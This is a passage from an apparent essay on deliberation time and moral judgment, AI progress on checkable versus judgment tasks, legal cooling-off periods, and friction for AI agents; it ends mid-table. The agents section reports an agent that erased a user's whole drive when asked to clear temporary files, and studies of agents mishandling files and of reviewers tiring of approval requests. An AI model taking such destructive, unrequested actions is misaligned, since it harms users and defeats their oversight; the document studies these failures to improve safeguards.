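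In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's larger purchases contained meat. After it, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

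Both groups spent the same amount of time on moral philosophy, so the difference came from what they thought about. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching had the effect. It could have been the argument, the video or a wish to go along with classmates. The article argued for vegetarianism, so someone who thinks eating meat is harmless could call the result successful propaganda.

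Deliberative polls are designed to avoid that problem by giving people balanced material. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed the method, starts by giving a random sample of the public a questionnaire. Participants then read briefings that both sides have checked, talk in small moderated groups, question competing experts and answer the questionnaire again. In September 2019, he and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. A control group of about 840 answered the same questions without taking part.

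Some opinions changed substantially over the weekend. The share of the Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among the Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's opinions changed little. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that the participants also voted differently from the control group a year later, which they attribute to the participants' greater engagement with politics.

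These are much bigger changes than anything in the trolley experiments, but besides time, the weekend gave people facts, opponents to talk to and a reason to pay attention. Nobody gave another group the same briefings and discussions in an afternoon, so we can't tell from the poll how much the length mattered. People who accept an invitation to spend four days discussing policy may also be more open than most to changing their minds. It is again debatable whether the new opinions were better, though it counts in their favour that people reached them after hearing the other side.

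### Seconds and years

Suter and Hertwig considered three minutes a long time for someone to think about a dilemma. Kennedy's advisers had six days, which is 2,880 times as long, and the moral changes in the historical record took decades. Results from one of these timescales may be very weak evidence about another.

If thinking time has diminishing returns, the first few minutes should help more than any that follow. The difference between eight seconds and three minutes should then be easy to see, yet across many studies of roughly this kind the effect is close to zero. This is evidence against the simple idea that moral judgment improves steadily the longer a person thinks. People may not even use the time they have. When Suter and Hertwig let students deliberate for as long as they liked, the students took 12 seconds on average.

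But a trolley problem is a poor model of a decision about a new weapon or a new kind of mind. The story contains every relevant fact, so people can't investigate, consult anyone or see how an early step turns out, which is most of what they would do with a spare month. In the classroom and deliberative-polling studies, where people did get new arguments and information, their views moved by 14 to 41 percentage points. On this evidence, time matters mostly because of what people can do with it. An obedient AI that left its principal a free month but no critics to listen to might do as much harm as one that left no time at all.

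The experiments provide the least evidence about decisions made over a day to a few years, which include many consequential ones. Researchers can't randomly give one government a day to respond to a crisis and another a week. Laws that make people wait before a purchase or a divorce are closer to such an experiment, but they apply to private choices.

### Intuition as a check on theory

Gut feeling can stop people from acting on a monstrous theory, which is one reason to doubt that more reflection is always better. The experiments give this doubt some support. Most of the first answers that Bago and De Neys collected already took account of the number of lives. In an extra test, Suter and Hertwig distracted 34 people for three minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. On the high-conflict stories, these people rejected the sacrifice in 31% of their answers, the same share as people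 who had spent the three minutes deliberating. If quick judgments are that good, hurrying people may do less damage than is assumed in the argument about obedient AI.

The usual reply is that intuitions are only as reliable as the experience behind them. Trolley problems are odd, but everyone knows what it is like to push someone and knows that death is final. Nobody has comparable experience of Wei Dai's creatures in the game. A feeling that it is wrong to switch them off may come from a lifetime in which death was always final, and may be no guide where death isn't final.

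Reflection has a similar weakness in such cases, however. People often discover that a moral theory is wrong when it implies something that feels clearly wrong, and they can't do this where their feelings are unreliable. It is sensible to use reflection and intuition to check each other, by distrusting a theory that implies something horrible and also asking whether the horror is a response to anything that matters in the new situation. That takes longer than relying on either alone. People can also train their intuitions on small, reversible versions of a new problem, but then they have to wait for the results.

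## Measurements of how AI speeds up execution and judgment

AI models also learn by trial and error, and they learn fastest when results come back quickly. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to do what scored well. A computer can check a formal proof or test code without human help. But if the task is to choose a research topic or work out what a company owes its workers, someone has to judge each attempt or wait to see how it turns out.

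Suppose a model gets a hard task right once in 1,000 attempts. A perfect checking program finds the one success immediately. A person who spends ten minutes on each attempt needs about 167 hours. If they wrongly pass 1% of the failures, they pass about ten bad answers along with the good one. Training on those judgments would mostly reward mistakes. On moral questions, it might reward whatever the graders found agreeable.

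Recent progress has been uneven, as this would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warns that the speed-up may not be general, because AI companies deliberately worked on these subjects and computers can easily check the answers. Epoch AI saw no similar speed-up on another test, WeirdML, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

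Wei Dai raised this possibility in 2018 using the *polynomial hierarchy*, a concept from computer science that sorts problems roughly by how hard it is to check an answer. A completed sudoku is quick to check, but a plan that has to work whatever a rival does is harder, because the checker has to consider every move the rival could make. Dai worried that several ways of building safe AI would mainly speed up progress on problems like sudoku. Philosophical progress may be more like checking the plan, since a moral principle has to survive every objection. Or nobody may know how to state philosophical questions as problems of this kind.

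One reader asked how an AI that served its users could do harm in this way. Dai replied by imagining a world without nuclear weapons, where someone builds an AI that is superb at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had the weapons. But if several countries had the AI, and it did what each asked, they would get the weapons long before they got much better at anything else, including diplomacy.

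### How much faster execution has become

The best-known measure of what AI can carry out is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a five-hour horizon would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, though it may need more time or much less.

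Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). In the full title, they also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

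An eightfold rise in the horizon doesn't mean people get things done eight times as fast. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

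The most detailed evidence on the speed of actual work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

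Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

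Readers can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic, to keep information from competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The estimate was still higher than some well-informed people had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

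Experiments can isolate the effect of a particular model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave people eight working hours to speed up a program that trains AI. They randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a small pilot on a task with a single number to improve. It compared two AI models, and the speed-up over working with no AI could be much larger.

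Such gains shrink when the task is only part of a job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses Amdahl's law to argue that if half of a programmer's work is something other than coding, even instant coding can only double output. Some colleagues dispute the assumptions behind his wider analysis. A commenter on Kwa's post described a different limit: a team can now test many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. The team learns sooner which ideas are bad, but deciding what is worth building remains hard.

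### Judgment in research work

METR's November update also included tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Both results may be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would use. If so, the models' judgment in this area is poor but improving.

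Epoch AI tested six recent models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

OpenAI has similarly found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. Neither result measures wisdom, since an employee who did excellent research might still have poor moral judgment.

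### Tests of moral reasoning

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers have tried to score the reasoning instead of the conclusion. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some are everyday, such as whether to eat an unappetizing meal a friend cooked out of kindness, and others concern an AI system acting on its own. A group of 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 scoring criteria for each dilemma. A criterion might be whether an answer mentions a particular person the decision would affect, or whether it explains how two duties conflict.

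Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, or from −1 to −3 if it describes something a good answer avoids. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is roughly the share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs, that the answer earns. Suppose a dilemma had only three criteria, weighted 3, 2 and −3. An answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 6 of 8 points, or 75%.

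A high score means that a model covered the points the experts considered important, whatever it went on to recommend. The researchers tested this by having experts write careful analyses of 30 dilemmas, with a second group defending the opposite conclusions. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. So the scoring didn't favour either side, and full marks are too much to ask even of specialists. (The experts wrote only about 500 words each, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so these scores aren't a fair benchmark for models that write at length.)

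Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge didn't predict scores on moral reasoning. This would fit the idea that training on subjects with checkable answers doesn't carry over to moral reasoning, but a moderate correlation could easily be missed with so few models. Small models often beat larger ones from the same company, apparently because they write out more of their reasoning, so the test partly measures how much a model writes.

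Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test makes models look worse than they are. (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots.) They had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models included 84% to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' lists. Lists by four much smaller models included 81% to 86%, though those models' ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored only 53% to 58%. The small models evidently had most of the relevant moral knowledge but didn't use all of it in their answers.

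Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would contain. They had one AI model flag and rewrite such criteria and another review the changes. This altered 44% of all the criteria, and scores rose by an average of 18 points.

| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
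| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a very small model) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

The scores in the table may mean that the original criteria were too fussy and models reason well. Or the rewritten criteria may be so general that almost any sensible answer meets them, which would explain why Gemma 3 4B comes within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and Lazar also used AI to rewrite the criteria and judge the answers, which is another reason for caution, although they chose the strictest of three AI judges to do the rewriting.

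They also compared the points that the models and the philosophers listed for another 100 dilemmas. Points that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by 2.26 to 1. Nearly half of the models' extra points, 2,559 of 5,748, concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers' extra points were more often about consequences in the particular case, including effects on someone's career or on trust between people. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may be advice about reasoning more than moral considerations.

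Their claim is limited to structured dilemmas, where somebody has already noticed the moral problem and written it down. They cite other research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Philosophers are also inconsistent, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found with trolley problems. But millions of people may consult the same model, so its mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

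### Dai and Shah on whether the gap will grow

In 2019 Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, debated whether AI would leave moral and philosophical progress further behind, in comments on Dai's post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). Dai argued in the post that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions, and listed some ways people might get those answers. People could answer the questions first and build the answers into AI. They could instead come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI. Dai calls this solving *metaphilosophy*. AI could learn to do philosophy from humans. Humanity could stop developing technology and think for a very long time. Or AI could stay under its users' control and protect those who care about the questions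 while they work on them.

Shah was most optimistic about AI that stays under human control. Dai objected that competing companies would have to give users what they asked for, including risky things. He added that a cautious AI in a fast-moving world would have to keep asking people what they wanted, and the questions themselves might distort their values. Shah replied that people already face such problems without AI, and that AI could help, for example by holding back risky questions until it and its overseers understood what distorts values. AI should also make it easier to solve metaphilosophy, if that was the way forward. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so AI might do little for it compared with what it would do for technology.

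Shah had probably once agreed that AI would speed up technology more than philosophy, but had come to doubt it. Technology already advances faster than philosophy, so AI makes this problem worse only if the gap grows faster than it would have without AI. Shah suspected the gap might even shrink. Animals can use some technology but can't do philosophy, and humans are "just barely" capable of it, so AI may have more room to improve on humans in philosophy. Shah called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

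Dai gave several reasons to expect a growing gap. The most obvious way to use machine learning for philosophy is to train it on how humans do philosophy. That seemed risky to Dai, and nobody had proposed a better method, so people would have to accept either the risk or slower progress. Dai also expected developers to invest more in technical ability because customers would pay more for it.

Shah answered that most technology requires real-world experiments, which produce little data, whereas the internet is full of philosophical writing. Shah also expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because the process of developing it would somewhat resemble the evolution and learning that produced humans. Dai replied that scientific papers probably outnumber philosophical ones at least tenfold. Dai thought it more important that experiments reveal mistakes in science and engineering,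 so developers can push AI much harder in those fields. Dai said AI might acquire philosophical ability for the same unknown reasons that humans did, but asked how anyone would tell whether it was helping or leading people astray.

Shah granted that this was a strong argument, and also accepted the point about experiments where AI works directly on the problems. If AI has to work indirectly, such as by building on human reasoning, Shah thought the lack of experiments was a reason for pessimism about solving metaphilosophy but didn't show that technology would gain more. Shah identified the primary source of the problem as people's poor handling of moral questions in unfamiliar situations. Dai thought it reasonable to say that AI makes the problem more urgent without being its primary source, but still thought that moral progress would have a better chance of keeping up in a world without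 AI.

Their disagreement depends partly on how one measures the gap. Suppose that technology advances 10 units a year and moral understanding 2, so the gap grows by 8. If AI doubles both rates, they become 20 and 4, and the gap grows by 16 a year. To keep it growing by only 8, moral understanding would have to advance 12 units a year, six times its old rate. But if AI doubles both rates, society still reaches any given level of technology with the same moral understanding as it would have had without AI, only sooner. On that measure, the gap shrinks only if AI speeds up moral understanding more than technology (r/a above 1).

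The findings about where AI has improved mostly support Dai. Epoch AI found faster progress in subjects where computers can check the answers and that companies had chosen to work on, which fits Dai's arguments about experiments and money. The result of the METR task with philosophical arguments also supports Dai. The dispute over MoReBench illustrates Dai's last question. Two groups of philosophers and AI researchers marked much the same answers, but their results differed by 18 points, and no experiment could show which group was right.

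Zhu and Lazar's results are the best evidence for Shah's view. If even small models can list most of what philosophers consider relevant, they probably learned it from the plentiful human writing that Shah had in mind, without much extra effort by their developers. The improvement in METR's test-design task suggests that judgment can improve quickly too. A model could also be worse at philosophy than at coding and still speed philosophy up more, if philosophers had been slow enough before. Most of these tests measure how good models are, while Shah asks how fast people make progress with and without them.

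### What the measurements leave out

No study has answered that question, and it is hard to see how one could at present. METR could estimate that Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year because it had an index of benchmark scores to measure progress with. Nobody has a comparable measure for moral reflection. Counting philosophical papers would reward volume, and counting changed minds would not distinguish people who had learned something from people who had fallen for propaganda. So the speed-up of 2 for reflection in the earlier government department example remains an assumption, and these studies don't show whether it is too high or too low.

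Benchmarks also don't measure the decisions people make. An official may read only three of the 25 relevant considerations a model lists, or may never consult the model. A better test would randomly assign some hospital ethics committees an AI adviser for a year and compare their decisions with those of other committees. The researchers would still need a way to judge which decisions were better, and some effects on patients would take longer than a year to appear.

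## Field evidence on cooling-off periods, and AI agents that act without them

Many laws include *cooling-off periods*, which make people wait before a decision takes effect or let them undo it for a few days afterwards. American lawmakers have imposed them on gun buyers, door-to-door sellers and women seeking abortions, and South Korea and China have imposed them on divorcing couples. Because many of these rules began at different times in different places, researchers can compare people who had to wait with people who didn't. Most of these waits last between a day and three months, longer than any delay in the laboratory experiments on moral judgment.

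### Why a wait can change a choice

Economists often explain the value of waiting by *present bias*, the tendency to give whatever happens now extra weight over anything that happens later. Suppose a purchase brings pleasure worth 100 today and will cost 150 later, and the buyer counts every later amount at 0.6 of its size. Buying today scores

100 − (0.6 × 150) = 100 − 90 = +10,

so the buyer goes ahead. If the seller can deliver only next month, the pleasure and the cost both lie in the future. The score is then

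0.6 × (100 − 150) = −30,

and the buyer declines, without having learned anything new about the purchase.

The example works only if the buyer has to commit before the wait. If the shop sends the buyer home for a month and then offers the same thing for immediate collection, the score is +10 again. That kind of wait can still help with the *hot-cold empathy gap*, the difficulty that angry, frightened or excited people have in predicting what they will want once they are calm. It helps by letting them decide again after the feeling has passed. Either way, the person goes back to values they already held. Moral reflection can go further because it may change the values themselves, but going back to existing values would be enough to prevent many mistakes.

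### Guns

The best evidence that a short wait can save lives comes from handgun waiting periods. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in American states' waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. The typical wait was two to seven days. They compared the change in deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere over the same years, and found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state.

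States that choose to adopt a wait may differ in other ways, so Luca and colleagues also studied the federal Brady Act, which required a five-day wait in 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They again estimated a 17% reduction in gun homicides. Homicides by other means didn't rise significantly, so few would-be killers seem to have switched weapons. The evidence on suicide is weaker. The main analysis found 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, but that result didn't hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-run trend.

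Policing and drug use also changed differently from state to state, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't control for everything. The figures don't show what the buyers were thinking. Some may have calmed down, but others may have lost their opportunity or not bothered to come back, so a wait can prevent a killing even if nobody reflects.

### Divorce

Since 1 January 2021, Chinese couples who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying, during which either spouse can call off the divorce. In the first three months, 296,000 couples divorced, 72% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to Sixth Tone (2021). This comparison exaggerates the rule's effect because couples rushed to divorce in December, before it began (The New York Times, 2021), and those who applied in January couldn't finish until the end of the month at the earliest.

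*The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (2024) estimates that the rule cut registered divorces by 2.6 million a year. That is more than the fall from the peak of 4.04 million in 2019 to the low of 2.1 million in 2022, so the estimate makes sense only if divorces would otherwise have kept climbing. It also rests on seven years of national figures that include the pandemic. Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026) reports that divorces have since risen, from 1.274 million in the first half of 2024 to 1.383 million in the first half of 2026. They remain well below the pace of 2019.

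South Korea provides a better test because its local courts introduced waiting periods for divorce at different times from 2004 onwards. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013) used those differences and found that the wait lowered the divorce rate. *Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) found that as many couples filed for divorce as before but more of them cancelled, as one would expect if some couples file in anger and then change their minds.

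But a cancelled divorce isn't always a good outcome. Some people may cancel because of pressure from relatives or fear of their spouse, and the divorce rate doesn't separate them from couples who made up. China Digital Times reported the case of Kan Xiaofang, whose husband murdered her during their cooling-off period. Caixin Global's *Cooling-Off Periods for Divorcing Couples Could Put Abuse Victims in Danger* (2020) explains that the Chinese rule exempts people who go to court over domestic violence, but a lawsuit takes time too. In *How “Cooling Off” Periods Endanger The Vulnerable*, Mostow (2025) reviewed the American state laws that make couples live apart before a divorce, and argues that there is no evidence that they promote reconciliation.

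### Rights that consumers rarely use

For many purchases, American law lets the sale go through at once and gives the buyer three days to cancel. Few buyers do. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed 155 businesses that gave customers notice of this right, mostly home improvement contractors. Of them, 35% said customers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Sellers who gave only a written notice were about twice as likely to report no cancellations as those who also mentioned the right aloud (53% compared with 27%). One seller explained that mentioning it might "induce a cancellation".

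Low use could mean that customers were satisfied, or that the right to cancel had already discouraged sellers from using high-pressure tactics. Sovern doubts that so few cancellations could discourage anyone. An earlier survey, done for the Federal Trade Commission in 1981, found that about 82% of the buyers received their goods only after the three days were over, so they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought.

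People also dislike giving up something they already regard as theirs. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia tested how 759 consumers responded to a right to cancel and to an alternative in which a sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it later. In Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, one of them concludes that a right to cancel doesn't overcome people's attachment to what they own or their tendency to leave things as they are. This matters for the design of any wait, because a tired or distracted person will usually do nothing, and the sale will then stand unless it required confirmation.

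### When the wait itself does harm

Abortion laws in the United States make it possible to separate the effect of time to reflect from the effect of an extra trip to the clinic. Many states require counselling followed by a wait, most often of 24 hours. Some allow counselling by phone or online, so women make only one trip, while others require two. If time to reflect changed women's minds, both kinds of law should reduce abortions.

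*Cooling off or Burdened?* (Myers, 2021) found that mandatory waits before an abortion had no substantial effect when they required one trip to the clinic. Waits requiring two trips cut the abortion rate by 8.9%, raised births by 1.5% and increased second-trimester abortions by 19.1%. The effects on births were largest in counties with high poverty or unemployment and in those far from a clinic. Myers concludes that the two-trip laws burdened women rather than giving them a chance to reconsider. Tennessee introduced a 48-hour wait with two visits in 2015. *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (Lindo and Pineda-Torres, 2021) estimated that, after the change, the share of the state's abortions that took place in the second trimester rose by 48% to 73%, and the cost of getting an abortion rose by as much as $929 for some women.

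Opponents of abortion may welcome the lower total, but hardly anyone on either side wants abortions to happen later in pregnancy. The Supreme Court upheld such waits in 1992 partly because it expected them to help make the decision well considered, and these results give little sign that they did.

### Agents that buy and delete

AI agents now buy goods, send messages, delete files and place trades for individuals. An agent can carry out an angry or impulsive request within seconds, so its user no longer has to spend time writing a furious resignation letter or wait until morning for a car showroom to open.

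Agents do not necessarily use their speed to compare more options. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which put AI shoppers and sellers in a simulated market, shoppers accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Sellers in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by improving their product. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that ratings, prices and nudges swayed shopping agents far more than they swayed people. OpenAI's o4-mini had an 81-point bias towards higher-rated products, although customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality.

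These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may make better choices. Still, in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents choosing among products picked the first one listed in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products were otherwise similar. Telling an agent to ignore the order may not help. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), this instruction made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. A user who delegates a purchase to avoid buying on impulse may therefore still get something like an impulse purchase.

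Buyers can usually return a bad purchase, but deleted files may be lost permanently. In late 2025, a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity reported asking its agent to clear a project's temporary files. The agent instead erased the whole drive, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin. The user had chosen a mode that let the agent run commands without asking first.

Settings that let agents act without approval are a common factor in accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned off approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In another 31, the user had approved a request that showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

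### Asking for approval

Makers of agents usually try to prevent such accidents by having the software ask first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of caution in Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks. The Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that Google announced in 2025, uses digital *mandates* that the shopper signs. Shoppers who are present sign for the exact basket and price, while those who won't be present sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them.

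People who see many such requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading the requests. The company therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one of the requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

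Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than ordinary users. But other research also suggests that attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Approval rose most among those whose comments fell most, which looks more like carelessness than like reviewers learning that the code was good. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

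An agent that asks a person to approve every action can therefore be less safe than one that asks about only a few, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose an agent asks about 500 actions in a day, five of them dangerous and evenly spread. At the rates from Anthropic's test, the person would catch 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, which is about 0.3 of the five, or 6%. If a filter sent the person only ten requests, including four of the dangerous ones, they would catch about 0.7 at the 17% rate. That is more than twice as many but still very few, so a filter that blocks dangerous actions itself would help far more.

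Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check is meant to block destructive or irreversible actions and to make sure that an action fits what the user wanted. In a study of real sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. That is a sensible way to count an agent's mistakes, but it leaves out harmful actions that users did ask for, which matter most in the argument about obedient AI.

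### Clicks, delays, caps and undo windows

Besides asking for a click, an agent could put friction back by waiting for a set time before acting, stopping at a spending limit, or leaving an *undo window*, a period in which the user can reverse what it did.

| Friction | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation click | A few important steps that the user understands | People stop reading |
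| Timed delay | Choices made in anger or excitement | Harmful when the need is urgent |
| Spending cap | Many small purchases | Doesn't limit harm that costs no money |
| Undo window | Mistakes that the user soon notices | Fails once other people have acted |

Approval requests work better when there are fewer of them and they concern something worth thinking about. The users who approved 97% of Claude Code's commands rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that well-placed confirmations during a long task cut completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, presumably because people caught errors before the agent built on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone and warn more strongly when it can't.

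A timed delay does not depend on the user's attention, so it can't lose its effect in the same way. It is also the closest equivalent to a handgun wait. An agent could hold a resignation letter overnight and send it in the morning only if the user still wanted to. The abortion results are a reason not to add errands to the wait, and the Australian study suggests that the letter should lapse if the user does nothing.

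A spending cap uses present bias to the buyer's advantage. For someone who sets a limit on Sunday for the coming week, the pleasure and the cost both lie ahead, as they do for the buyer in the second calculation. The cap fails if the user can raise it on Friday night with one click, so increases should take effect only after a wait, as British gambling sites already require for deposit limits. Rules more complicated than a cap may be hard for people to write. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules users set in advance blocked 25 percentage points less unwanted activity than case-by-case approval did, in an early sample of 94 people. Users who approved actions case by case still allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

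Undo windows inconvenience the user least, because the action goes ahead immediately or almost immediately. Gmail holds a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send", which is long enough to notice a wrong address but hardly long enough to regret an insult. The window has to stay open until the user is likely to notice a mistake, unlike the three-day cooling-off period that ended before buyers had their goods. AI agents may make such windows harder to provide. If the recipient's agent reads a message and cancels a contract within five seconds, recalling the message no longer undoes the harm. A trade is even harder to reverse, because someone else has relied on it.

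### Who pays for friction

Each of these devices burdens people, often most heavily those with little time or money. The Chinese rule led scalpers in Guangzhou to sell appointments at divorce offices, and couples had to compete with them for slots. A parent who works two jobs may value an agent because it renews the insurance and argues with the phone company without asking them to check each step. A compulsory wait would take away some of that help, while a rich person could pay an assistant to deal with the delay.

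The lack of friction can hurt the same people, though. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that disadvantaged people are least able to absorb the loss when AI steers them into a bad choice they can't reverse. A mistaken $500 purchase that is a nuisance to one household could use up another's food budget for the month. This favours friction that takes no time when things go well, such as caps and undo windows, over friction that makes everyone wait.

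Many users don't want to be slowed down, and companies have good reason to listen to them. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time" and uses the automatic check for all his coding. Yet when Claude reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review himself. Kai can reasonably decide how much risk to take with his own work. It is less clear that users should have that choice when the risk falls on other people, because not every user will be as considerate as Kai.

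## Institutions designed to decide slowly

Some institutions deliberately slow decisions that affect other people. Parliaments vote twice, stock exchanges halt trading, and scientists have stopped promising experiments to find out whether they were safe. A delay only postpones the decision if the same people return with the same information. It can do more if it brings in new evidence, people who had no say before, or a second vote that could reverse the first.

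| Institution | What causes the delay | How long it lasts | Who can shorten or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish constitutional amendments | Two identical votes with an election between them | 6 to 13 months in three recent cases | A committee can waive a nine-month minimum, but not the election |
| US constitutional amendments | States vote after Congress has | 100 days to 202 years | Nobody |
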